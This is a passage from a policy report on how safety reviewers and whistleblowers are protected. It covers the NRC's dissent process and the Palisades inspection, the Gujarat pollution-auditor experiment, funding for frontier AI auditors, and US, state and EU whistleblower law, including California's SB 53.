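But the people in a dispute often disagree about how serious the problem is, and the NRC now has to estimate that before anyone has examined the case in depth. If it ranks a serious problem as minor, the dissenter may get a quick and shallow review. A panel may also struggle to run new calculations or find an outside expert in three weeks, when it once had 75 business days for its report. Two non-concurrences are too few to show how the process will handle a hard case. Mike King, the executive director for operations, says the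 changes will not make reviews less thorough.

Political pressure could matter more than the timetable. In 2025 a commissioner, the executive director for operations and the general counsel lost their posts, and a participant in a roundtable at Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy said the removals undermined the NRC's independence. The executive director decides most DPO appeals, so after one is dismissed, the next may feel less safe siding with a dissenter. E&E News' *DOGE told regulator to 'rubber stamp' nuclear* describes pressure on the agency from DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team. The White House also began to review the NRC's regulatory decisions. According to E&E News' *How the NRC lost its independence*, one person familiar with the discussions said the aim was to have "no daylight" between the White House and the NRC.

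Others think the alarm is overdone. Breakthrough Journal's *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* argues that presidents and Congress have always had political influence over the commission, though it agrees that nobody should press the NRC to approve a project before its safety evaluation is complete. *'Independence does not mean isolation'* (Acharya, 2026) reports that Ho Nieh, the NRC's chair, defended the agency's autonomy in June 2026 while arguing that rising demand for power requires faster licensing. The agency has become faster. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat who had warned of interference at the NRC, noted in *Opening Remarks of Ranking Member Whitehouse* (2026) that it had issued one reactor permit months early and completed its fastest licence renewal.

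An NRC engineer who considers filing a DPO now has to think about explaining a delay to managers whose jobs look less secure than in 2024. None of this proves that engineers are holding back objections, and a fast approval may simply reflect better management.

### Palisades: silence in the quality department

The NRC still checks whether workers at nuclear plants are afraid to raise concerns. In the summer of 2026 it inspected Palisades, a closed Michigan reactor that its owner, Holtec, was preparing to restart. Inspectors found that most employees felt free to speak up, but that those in the supply-chain and quality-assurance departments were hesitant. The hesitancy in quality assurance is especially worrying because its staff check other people's work. Managers already had information that could have alerted them to the problem, but their response to it had not worked.

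The NRC found no violations and did not hold up the restart. It reasoned that other safeguards, such as independent checks and supervision, would keep the plant safe. This response was much milder than its treatment of Millstone, where the problem had lasted for years and affected the whole site. The distinction is reasonable, although the quality department is itself one of the plant's independent checks.

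The inspection followed up on information that came partly from the NRC's routine inspections. In March 2026 the agency voted for changes that, together with others made or proposed, cut the hours for those inspections by 38%, according to NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The NRC justifies the cut by saying that reactors have become safer since 2000. But inspectors who spend less time at a plant have fewer chances to notice that people there have stopped raising concerns.

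Workers can also complain to the NRC directly. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) reports that the agency opened more investigations of alleged retaliation in fiscal year 2025 than the year before, but far fewer than before the pandemic. As with DPOs, the lower number is hard to interpret.

In its letter about Palisades, the NRC asked Holtec to have an independent organisation evaluate the work environment, and to explain how the evaluators would be independent of the departments concerned. The NRC had approved the overseers itself at Millstone, but at Palisades it asked to see and discuss the plan and left the choice of evaluator to Holtec. A field experiment with pollution auditors in India tested how much that choice can matter.

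## A field experiment on who chooses and pays the auditor

In 2009 and 2010, four economists, including Duflo and Greenstone, chose and paid the pollution auditors at 233 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, while 240 similar factories continued to hire and pay their own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports the results. In every audit market the economists knew of, the company being audited hired its own auditor. Carmakers also choose and pay their safety assessors, and Boeing pays the employees who certify its aircraft.

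### Audits that cost less than the measurements

Gujarat's High Court set up the audit system in 1996 because government inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits. Each plant with a high potential to pollute had to hire an audit firm every year. The auditors made three visits of about a day each and measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and boiler chimney. They sent their report to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

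The court included some safeguards. Auditors needed relevant degrees, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports. But a plant could still shop around for a lenient auditor, so a reputation for leniency helped a firm win business.

Low prices suggest that many auditors skipped some of the work. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. Control plants that disclosed a price paid 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost about 40,000. In a companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the same researchers write that many of the most reputable auditors had cut back or closed their audit businesses because they couldn't produce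 accurate reports at a profit. Regulators distrusted the reports and were unwilling to act on them, according to *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* by J-PAL, a research network to which the four economists belong.

### The four changes

The sample was all 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat that needed an audit from a private firm. The researchers chose about half of them at random for a new system:

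1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
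4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the control plants. The auditors there had no warning, and the results did not affect their pay. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at plants in both groups.

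### How a repeat measurement exposes a false pass

The legal limit for particles in chimney gas was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Suppose an auditor passes five plants, and a college then measures the same chimneys. The numbers here are invented.

| Plant | Auditor's reading | Repeat reading | Result of the repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 140 | 230 | Fail |
| B | 145 | 160 | Fail |
| C | 138 | 120 | Pass |
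| D | 142 | 310 | Fail |
| E | 147 | 190 | Fail |

The evidence against the auditor comes from all five plants together. Plant B's result alone proves little, because a boiler may have run harder on the second day. Across the five plants, honest errors should roughly cancel out, but this auditor's readings are 60 milligrams too low on average. They also lie within 9 milligrams of one another, while the repeat readings range from 120 to 310. An auditor who invents numbers is likely to choose ones that pass without looking suspiciously good.

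To combine results for different pollutants, the researchers divided each gap by the standard deviation of that pollutant's repeat readings, a measure of how widely they vary. If the standard deviation for particles were 100 milligrams, this auditor's average gap would be −0.6. The actual average across all pollutants at control plants was −0.3.

Repeating one visit in five at random is enough to make cheating risky. An auditor who invents the readings on ten visits has only about an 11% chance that none of them is repeated.

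### Fewer false passes, and less pollution from the worst plants

At the control plants, auditors reported 93% of particle readings as within the limit and 73% as between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. In the repeat measurements, only 19% of readings fell in that band and 59% were above the limit. If plants had caused the auditors' cluster of readings just below the limit by aiming to comply by a small margin, the repeat readings would have shown the same cluster.

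Across all pollutants, auditors at control plants reported almost 85% of readings as compliant, while the repeat measurements found about 56% compliant. The new system cut this 29-percentage-point gap by 23 points, or about 80%. But some false reporting continued, as auditors at treatment plants still put 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements.

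Several audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the treatment plants, so the improvement didn't come only from more honest firms joining the experiment. This is perhaps the most useful finding for anyone designing a review system, because it means the rules can change how the same reviewers behave.

Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly in wastewater. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty control plants account for part of the result, and the estimated fall shrinks to 0.11 when the researchers cap the top 1% of readings. They argue against the cap because those plants had long records of violations.

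The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. More honest audits changed a plant's behaviour where it expected the regulator to act on them, and the regulator usually reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations. A plant at 12 times the limit therefore had a strong reason to get down to four times the limit, but much less reason to go further.

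The researchers also tested whether more government inspections would help, using a group of plants where the number of inspections roughly doubled. According to preliminary results in the companion report by Duflo and colleagues, the regulator cited these plants for violations more than twice as often, but their pollution did not fall significantly. The estimates are too imprecise to show that better audits work better than more inspections, but they suggest that extra checks achieve little if penalties don't follow.

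Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the new audit system at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that the regulator changed its rules in 2015 to require random assignment of auditors. The experiment lasted only two years, so it can't show whether auditors and the people who recheck them would eventually collude.

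### Was it the money, the assignment or the checking?

The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from no longer having plants pay their auditors. Every plant in the treatment group got a randomly assigned auditor, central payment and repeat measurements together, and the sample was too small to test each change separately.

The researchers expected the effect of each change to depend on the others. If auditors were paid from a central pool but plants still chose them, a plant could pick a lenient one. Without checks, an auditor could simply keep a higher fee or give part of it back to the plant as a bribe. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

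The accuracy bonus began a year later than the rest of the treatment, which provides some evidence of its separate effect. Reported pollution at treatment plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, with no similar jump at control plants. This suggests that the bonus helped, but something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors at control plants became more accurate after a recent check on their work, which is tentative evidence that the repeat measurements also helped.

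The closest evidence they cite on the effect of payment alone comes from credit ratings. Strobl and Xia compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, where one agency charged the companies and the other charged investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. This suggests that the source of the fee matters, though the study was not an experiment.

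### Bias without conscious dishonesty

An auditor who invents a reading knows it is false, but a safety reviewer usually has to make a judgment and can favour the client even while trying to be fair.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested this on 139 auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms. Each auditor read five invented cases in which accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half were told that the company in the case had hired them, and half that they worked for an outsider thinking of investing in it. Auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the potential investor.

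An effect of eight percentage points is notable because the client relationship was hypothetical and no real fee depended on the answer. But the evidence is fairly weak. If the client made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about 4% of the time. When the auditors gave their own view of the correct accounting, the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. The auditors may also have been unusually strict, because they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a criminal conviction, and because the consent form mentioned "bias".

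To find out whether people believe their own biased judgments, the researchers ran a second experiment with 112 people who were not professional auditors. Some played the buyer or seller of a company, and others advised them. After giving their public advice, the advisers privately estimated the company's value and could earn extra money if they came close to an expert panel's estimate, which was $14 million. Sellers' advisers estimated $17.6 million on average and buyers' advisers $9.8 million. Because they were rewarded for accuracy and no longer had a reason to please the client, most of them probably believed their estimates. They knew their role had influenced them but greatly underestimated how much.

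Advisers on a flat fee were not significantly less biased than those whose pay depended on the sale price. In a third experiment, advisers who never met their clients were not significantly less biased than those who did. Each comparison involved only 56 advisers split among six groups, so it could easily have missed a real difference. Still, the results give reason not to assume that a fixed fee makes a reviewer impartial. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) presents a theory, called "moral seduction", of why professionals often fail to notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

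### Can engineering review copy Gujarat?

Two competent teams measuring the same chimney can expect similar answers. Some engineering findings are almost as easy to check. In the steering example from the section on car standards, a second assessor could see that the failure analysis omits the shared voltage regulator. Another team could rerun a sample of a robotaxi's simulated crashes and compare the results with the safety case.

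Two honest experts may disagree about whether the company simulated enough kinds of crash. A bonus for matching the second reviewer would then reward guessing what that reviewer will say. Looking for a pattern over many reviews would be safer, such as an assessor who is nearly always more lenient than colleagues who examine the same evidence independently. But this requires a lot of reviews, and a carmaker may launch only a few new systems a year.

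Random assignment also requires enough auditors who can do one another's work. Gujarat had 42 audit firms active in the experiment's first year, all using standard methods. Few outsiders know a new flight-control system as well as its designers do, so its assessors would be much harder to replace. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about a client takes a lot of work. Longer assignments save effort but give the auditor more time to become attached to the client.

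Pollution auditors could also take their own samples, while an engineering reviewer often has to rely on the company's documents and test results.

### Who could pay AI auditors?

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) consider similar changes for companies that build the most capable AI models. They write that assessors now get most of their money from philanthropy and from the AI companies themselves. Other possible sources are insurers, a fund run by a regulator, a levy on the industry, or businesses that use AI in high-stakes work. They don't recommend a particular alternative because there is so little evidence on how well each works, but they call for progress towards one by the end of 2026.

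A fund run by a regulator would be closest to the Gujarat system, especially if the regulator also assigned the auditors. An industry levy could work the same way, but if an industry body also chose the auditors, the companies might collectively pick lenient ones. Insurers have a financial reason to seek accurate estimates of risk, though mainly for harms they would have to pay for.

*Outsider Oversight* (2022) favours letting a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or paying auditors from a central fund. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) predicts fewer conflicts of interest when a public body appoints private auditors, but warns of delays and says these auditors may get less access to evidence than the public body would.

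AI auditing has two problems that a new source of money would not solve. The first is a shortage of experts. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist organisations have only a few hundred full-time staff working on the safety of the most capable models. The second is that an AI auditor has few potential clients. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees, and an AI auditor with five equal clients would get 20% from each.

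The second problem is that AI companies mostly submit to outside evaluation voluntarily, so an evaluator who publishes harsh findings may lose access to the next model. This pressure would remain even if the company did not pay the evaluator. Removing it would probably require a legal right of access, or at least a contract that the company could not end because of a bad report.

Repeat measurement may be the easiest part of the experiment to copy. Brundage and colleagues want auditors of the most advanced companies to rerun a sample of the companies' internal tests and check that staff carried them out as described. Someone would still have to check the auditors' own work. Brundage and colleagues propose a separate body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Gujarat's regulator already had a similar power before the experiment, but false reports were common when nobody routinely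 repeated the auditors' measurements.

A later section covers the outside auditors that AI companies have promised to hire. Changing who pays those auditors would do little to help a safety reviewer on the company's own staff, who may have to rely on employment law if managers retaliate.

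## What the law gives to people who object

In the United States, separate federal statutes for different industries protect workers who warn about unsafe products, but no single federal law covers everyone. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department, enforces the whistleblower provisions of 25 of these statutes. Under most of them, an employer may not punish a worker for certain kinds of report, and a worker who suffers retaliation can claim their job back. If the carmaker in the earlier example dismissed the assessor who rejected its steering system, it could still release the system while the assessor pursued a claim.

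### The parts of a retaliation claim

OSHA's *Moving Ahead for Progress in the 21st Century Act (MAP-21)* contains the statute for car workers, which took effect in 2012. The assessor can use it only after making a protected report, such as telling the employer or the US transportation secretary about "any motor vehicle defect". A written rejection that describes the shared voltage regulator would probably count, even though ISO 26262 is voluntary.

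The employer must also have known about the report. This is easy to show for a signed assessment and harder for an anonymous letter, because the employee may have to prove that a manager guessed who wrote it.

The assessor must also have suffered harm, such as dismissal. The statute covers pay and the "terms, conditions, or privileges of employment" too, so a worse posting could qualify.

The report must also have been a "contributing factor" in the harm, but not necessarily the main one. Suppose the company lays off its 50 lowest-ranked engineers. The assessor ranked well above that group before the rejection but fell into it afterwards, when a manager marked them down for being difficult. The layoffs are genuine, but the report still contributed to the assessor's dismissal.

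The company has a defence if it can show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing without the report. This is a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not". A written decision to close the assessor's office, dated before the rejection, would be good evidence, and much stronger than a bad appraisal written the week after.

Safety reviewers face an extra difficulty because objecting is their job. A company can argue that it dismissed a reviewer for being slow, rigid or wrong, and its managers may sincerely believe it.

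### From complaint to court

A car worker's claim goes through these stages:

1. The worker files a complaint with the Labor Department within 180 days of the retaliation.
2. OSHA has 60 days to investigate and hear the company's side.
3. If OSHA finds reasonable cause to believe the worker, it orders the company to take them back. Either side can ask for a hearing within 30 days, but this does not suspend the order to reinstate the worker.
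4. The department has 120 days after the hearing to issue a final order.
5. If 210 days have passed since the complaint without a final decision, the worker can start again in a federal court, with a jury if either side wants one.

A worker who wins gets the old job, back pay, compensation for other losses and legal costs.

The aviation statute (OSHA's *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century*) and the nuclear statute (OSHA's *Energy Reorganization Act (ERA)*) use the same burdens of proof and offer much the same remedies, but they differ in other ways that can decide a case.

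| | Cars | Aviation | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers covered | Vehicle makers, part suppliers and dealers | Airlines, holders of FAA certificates for aircraft, and their contractors and suppliers | Nuclear licensees, applicants and contractors, plus the NRC and the Energy Department |
| Subject of a protected report | A defect, or a breach of safety or reporting rules | An alleged breach of FAA rules or other federal law on aviation safety | An alleged breach of the nuclear statutes |
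| Refusing to take part | Protected if the worker reasonably believes the activity breaks vehicle-safety law | No separate protection | Protected if the practice is unlawful and the worker has told the employer so |
| Deadline to complain | 180 days | 90 days | 180 days |
| Right to go to court if the department is slow | After 210 days | None | After one year |

The Boeing manager who lost a promotion interview after reporting undue pressure could have used the aviation statute, but only within 90 days, and people don't always learn that quickly why they missed a promotion. The inspectors at seat 50 were in a stronger position, even though they had no separate right to refuse, because when they explained that the technician had no instructions, they were reporting a possible breach of FAA rules.

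Curtis Ewbank's proposal for synthetic airspeed would have been harder to protect, because no regulation required the system. The car statute is broader, since a worker can report a defect without showing that anyone has broken a rule.

The federal car statute is narrower about who receives the report. It covers information given to the employer or the transportation secretary, but the anonymous letter about Cruise went to a California agency. California's general whistleblower law does cover reports to state agencies, though only reports of legal violations, so a belief that the company wasn't ready to launch would not be enough by itself.

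Nuclear workers have to wait longer to get their jobs back, because the department can order reinstatement only after a hearing. But the statute treats the NRC as an employer, so it also covers the agency's own engineers.

### The product can still ship

None of these remedies stops a release. A car worker may refuse to take part in something they reasonably believe to be illegal, but the company can give the task to someone else. At Thiokol, Allan McDonald refused to sign the launch recommendation, and Joseph Kilminster signed it instead. A modern retaliation statute might have protected McDonald's job, but it would not have stopped the shuttle launch.

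The nuclear statute explicitly separates the question of whether a hazard exists from the question of whether the company retaliated against the worker who reported it. The NRC must not delay action on a substantial safety hazard because the worker has also filed a retaliation complaint, and it must not treat the worker's defeat in that case as evidence that the hazard doesn't exist. This is sensible, since a company can have a good reason to dismiss someone who is right about a hazard. But it also means that a worker who wins the retaliation case gets no decision about the hazard.

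### Kim Gwang-ho and the Hyundai engines

In 2015 Congress added a financial reward for car workers who report safety problems. Under the Motor Vehicle Safety Whistleblower Act (*Whistleblower incentives and protections* in the U.S. Code), an employee or contractor whose information leads to more than $1 million in penalties can receive 10% to 30% of what the government collects. The information must be new to the government and concern a problem likely to cause an unreasonable risk of death or serious injury.

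In 2016, Kim Gwang-ho, a Hyundai engineer in South Korea, flew to Washington with an internal report from the company's quality team (Posky, 2021, *NHTSA Gives Hyundai Safety Whistleblower $24 Million*). He told NHTSA, the federal vehicle-safety regulator, that Hyundai was not doing enough about an engine defect. Axios' *U.S. auto safety regulator awards over $24M to Hyundai whistleblower* (2021) describes engines that seized and caught fire.

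Hyundai dismissed Kim later that year, accusing him of leaking company secrets. A South Korean government commission told the company to take him back. The American reward programme could pay someone who worked abroad, but Kim had to rely on Korean law to protect his job.

NHTSA concluded that Hyundai and its sister company Kia had recalled more than 1.6 million vehicles too late and had given the agency inaccurate information. In November 2020 the companies agreed to penalties of up to $210 million, of which only $81 million was cash for the government. A year later NHTSA awarded Kim $24.3 million, the maximum 30% of that cash. Kim's lawyers called it the largest whistleblower award in the car industry worldwide, according to Claims Journal's *Auto Safety Regulator Awards Over $24M to Hyundai Motor Whistleblower* (2021).

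Kim waited about five years, and the programme's final rules did not come out until December 2024, nine years after the Act. Congress had given the Transportation Department 18 months to write them (Mayer Brown, 2024). NHTSA could pay awards in the meantime, but potential whistleblowers had to take a large career risk without detailed rules on how to qualify.

An award this size can make up for a lost career, but it depends on a penalty, which usually comes after the harm. A safety reviewer who persuades a company not to launch a dangerous car prevents the violation, so there is no fine to share. Even after a violation, the award can be modest. Cruise's $1.5 million penalty from NHTSA would have allowed an award of $150,000 to $450,000. An employee might not have qualified even for that, because Cruise sent NHTSA the full video the day after the crash.

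If a company has an internal reporting system that protects employees from retaliation, the Act also normally requires a whistleblower to use it first to receive an award. Exceptions apply to people who reasonably expect retaliation or believe that the company already knows about the problem. Someone in Robbie Miller's position at Uber, who had already written to seven executives and lawyers, would have had little trouble meeting this condition.

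### How complaints end

OSHA rarely rules in favour of a worker. In the 2023 fiscal year, it recorded 3,649 outcomes under all its statutes and found retaliation in 23 cases, or 0.6%. OSHA dismissed 2,154 cases, the parties settled 868, workers withdrew 562, and 42 moved to court. The totals for the three safety industries in fiscal years 2018 to 2023 are similar in pattern.

| Outcome, 2018–2023 | Cars | Aviation | Nuclear |
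|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA found retaliation | 0 | 13 | 2 |
| Settled | 8 | 81 | 43 |
| Dismissed | 18 | 330 | 91 |
| Withdrawn | 3 | 60 | 17 |
| Moved to federal court | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 33 | 484 | 159 |

More than 15 of these 676 workers may have had a good case. Employers have most reason to settle the claims they expect to lose, so a strong complaint may never reach a finding. Counting settlements, about 22% of the workers got something. The figures don't show how much, and a settlement can mean anything from a few weeks' pay to a large sum. They also don't show how many of the dismissed complaints were weak and how many were true but hard to prove.

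OSHA opened only 21 retaliation cases in the car industry in six years, though the industry has well over a million workers. Retaliation may be rare there, workers may not know about the statute, or they may prefer to leave quietly with a good reference.

Most complaints don't lead to an investigation. In fiscal year 2025, OSHA received 14,125 complaints and opened 3,352 cases. Many of the rest belonged with another agency.

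Investigations also take far longer than the statutes allow. In early 2020 OSHA took an average of 279 days to close one, up from 238 in a 2015 audit, according to Law360's *Key OSHA Virus Whistleblower Insights From Watchdog Audit*. A car worker could have gone to court more than two months before the average investigation ended, but an aviation worker did not have that option and had to wait.

The Department of Labor's Office of Inspector General audited one OSHA region's handling of whistleblower complaints in *Region IX Whistleblower Protection Program Complaints Were Not Complete or Timely* (2020). Of 75 investigations, 66 missed the legal deadline, by an average of 634 days, according to Whistleblower Network News' *OIG Clears OSHA Office of Misconduct but Documents Major Problems*. The auditors chose that region because of allegations about its work, so other regions may have been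 faster.

OSHA has since used special teams to clear old cases, which cut the average age of its open investigations from 187 days to 151 in the 2025 fiscal year. These figures are not directly comparable with the 279 days, because open cases will be older by the time they close. OSHA's whistleblower staff also fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025, according to Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL’s Administration of Whistleblower Protections*.

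Under its 2027 budget proposal, OSHA would keep only complaints made under its own workplace-safety law. Cases under the other 24 statutes, including those covering car, aviation and nuclear workers, would move to a new Office of Civil Rights in the Labor Department, along with 38 of the 114 posts. A specialised office could be quicker, but its investigators would have to handle subjects as different as aircraft certification and securities fraud.

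### What happens to employees who expose fraud

OSHA's statistics cover only people who file complaints. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales instead examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who had revealed each one. Employees had revealed about 17% of them. In 82% of the cases where the employee's name was public, that person was fired, resigned under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed.

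That percentage probably overstates the risk for an ordinary objector. It covers people who exposed large frauds under their own names, and leaves out those who stayed anonymous or persuaded a manager to fix a problem quietly. Engineers who object to a launch also do not usually accuse their colleagues of a crime. But the whistleblowers were mostly right about serious wrongdoing, and being right did little to protect their careers.

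The same researchers found that financial rewards encourage employees to report fraud. Employees revealed about 41% of the frauds in health care, where they can share in what the government recovers from fraud against public programmes, compared with 14% in other industries. Health-care fraud may be easier for staff to notice, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. Still, the result supports the case for programmes like the one that paid Kim.

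### Dangers that break no law

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them. Those laws mostly protect people who report illegal activity. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that the risks that worried the employees weren't illegal yet.

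People who object have the least law to rely on in new industries, because legislators usually write safety rules after they have seen what goes wrong. An aircraft inspector can cite decades of regulations, while an AI researcher who thinks a model is too dangerous to release may have only a test result and a company policy.

### Who may report what under California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly closes this gap for companies that build the most capable AI models. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. An employee's job determines what they may safely report.

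| Worker | Violations of the law, including SB 53 | Catastrophic dangers that break no law |
|---|---|---|
| Employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Protected | Protected |
| Any other employee | Protected | Not protected |
| Contractor or outside evaluator | Not protected | Not protected |

The law calls the first group "covered employees". The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the definition is unclear. It could include everyone who works on information security, because the harmful theft of a model is one kind of critical safety incident, or only the team that deals with catastrophic risk. An engineer may have to decide whether to speak up before a court has settled the question. The exclusion of contractors is also serious, because AI companies often hire them to look for dangerous behaviour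 in new models.

Under the law as published on FindLaw, a covered employee can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk from the company's work has put the public in "specific and substantial danger".

Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

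A biosecurity specialist whose tests show that a model could help someone make a nerve agent would probably qualify. A colleague who thinks a chatbot will encourage hundreds of vulnerable people to harm themselves would not, because any deaths would occur in separate incidents. The definition also excludes a cyberattack that a person directs the model to carry out, however large.

Reports of violations may prove more useful. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. If a company promised to run certain tests before every release and then skipped them, any employee could report the breach without estimating how many people might die. The employee could also report a materially false public statement about these risks. But a company can reduce its legal exposure by promising less.

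SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must update the person who made the report every month and share reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except those a report accuses. This would have helped Miller, who reportedly got no reply from the executives. But the Institute for Law & AI points out that a company can probably work out who wrote a report, especially if only covered employees can use the channel, and that the law does not explicitly forbid the company from trying.

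An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, with the same burdens of proof as under the federal statutes. The court can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's conduct is discouraging other employees from speaking up. This is an improvement on waiting 279 days for an investigator. The state's penalty for retaliation is only $10,000, a negligible amount for a large AI company.

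SB 53 protects a person who warns of a danger even when no law has been broken, but it makes no one responsible for acting on the warning, so the warning may achieve nothing. The Institute for Law & AI finds that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law. The state's emergency-services office receives incident reports from companies but lacks clear power to make them change anything, and no federal agency has established authority over these risks.

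### New York, Washington and Brussels

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, New York's counterpart to SB 53, in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The act has no whistleblower section, but New York's general whistleblower law is already broader than California's. The New York law covers contractors as well as employees, and it protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if nobody has broken a law. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a danger to one person can be enough. A safety researcher in New York may therefore have better protection than one in San Francisco.

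A federal law could remove such differences, but Congress hasn't passed one. Republican and Democratic senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025. The bill would protect employees who report legal violations, security weaknesses or a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger. They could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers. According to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, a worker who suffered retaliation could get their job back with double back pay.

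The whistleblower bill went to a Senate committee the day its sponsors introduced it, and LegisLetter listed no further action as of June 2026. In August, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to strengthen and pass it. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) think the bill already meets most of the requirements for a good law, but warn that it could leave out contracted evaluators and people who report violations of state AI laws. The second gap matters because the main legal duties on AI companies currently come from states such as California. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that attempts to pass other AI safety bills stalled in September. If the whistleblower bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

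The European Union adopted a general Whistleblower Directive in 2019, which each member state implements through its own laws. Since 2 August 2026 it has also applied to reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act. It protects employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation. Once a worker shows that they made a report and then suffered harm, the employer must prove that it acted for another reason. The directive also protects people who go public in some circumstances, such as when they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure.

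The EU AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, opened an online channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. For about the first eight months, people who used it to report breaches of the AI Act could not rely on the EU's whistleblower directive to protect them if their employer found out.

Europeans who report a danger are also less likely to lose protection because it breaks no law. The AI Act requires makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a serious danger is more likely to be a breach. The directive also covers conduct that is technically legal but defeats the purpose of the rules. However, many of the people who build these models work in California under American contracts. They can report to the AI Office, but European employment law probably won't save their jobs.

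### Employers' concerns

Companies worry about weak or tactical claims. An employee who expects a bad appraisal can raise a safety concern first, and the manager may need clear and convincing evidence to justify the appraisal. Even an unfounded complaint costs money, because investigators often want extensive documents and several interviews, according to Conn Maciel Carey, a law firm that advises employers. If the complaint is frivolous, the car and aviation statutes let the Labor Department award the employer no more than $1,000 in legal fees.

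The dismissal figures partly support this concern, though an honest complaint can also fail. The law screens out some weak claims by requiring OSHA to dismiss any complaint that contains no initial evidence of a link between the report and the harm. A much higher penalty for losing would deter bad claims, but it would also deter honest workers who cannot see the company's internal emails and don't know how strong their case is.

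Conn Maciel Carey advises companies to train managers and document their decisions carefully. This is good advice for an employer with a fair reason to dismiss someone, but it can also help an unfair employer, which may spend months collecting small complaints about an engineer before acting.

Evidence that a model is dangerous may include trade secrets, such as details of how it works, or ways to get around its safeguards, and publishing these could help competitors or criminals. Most of these laws therefore protect reports to managers and government agencies and give little or no protection to leaks. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer.

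That immunity applies only to reports of a suspected violation of law. An AI engineer who gives an agency confidential test results about a danger that breaks no law could keep their job under SB 53 and still face a dispute over trade secrets. Hyundai's accusation against Kim shows that this threat is realistic, even when the regulator later agrees with the whistleblower. Few employees will want to be the first to test the question in an American court, although several safety engineers have recently sued over losing their jobs.

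## Safety staff who sued after losing their jobs, 2025 and 2026

Four people who say they lost their jobs after raising safety concerns sued their former employers in 2025 and 2026. Robert Gruendel worked on humanoid robots at Figure AI, Devin Kim on the Grok chatbot at xAI, Briahna O'Neill on a pilotless air taxi at Boeing's subsidiary Wisk, and Javier Medrano on Tesla's self-driving tests in Houston.

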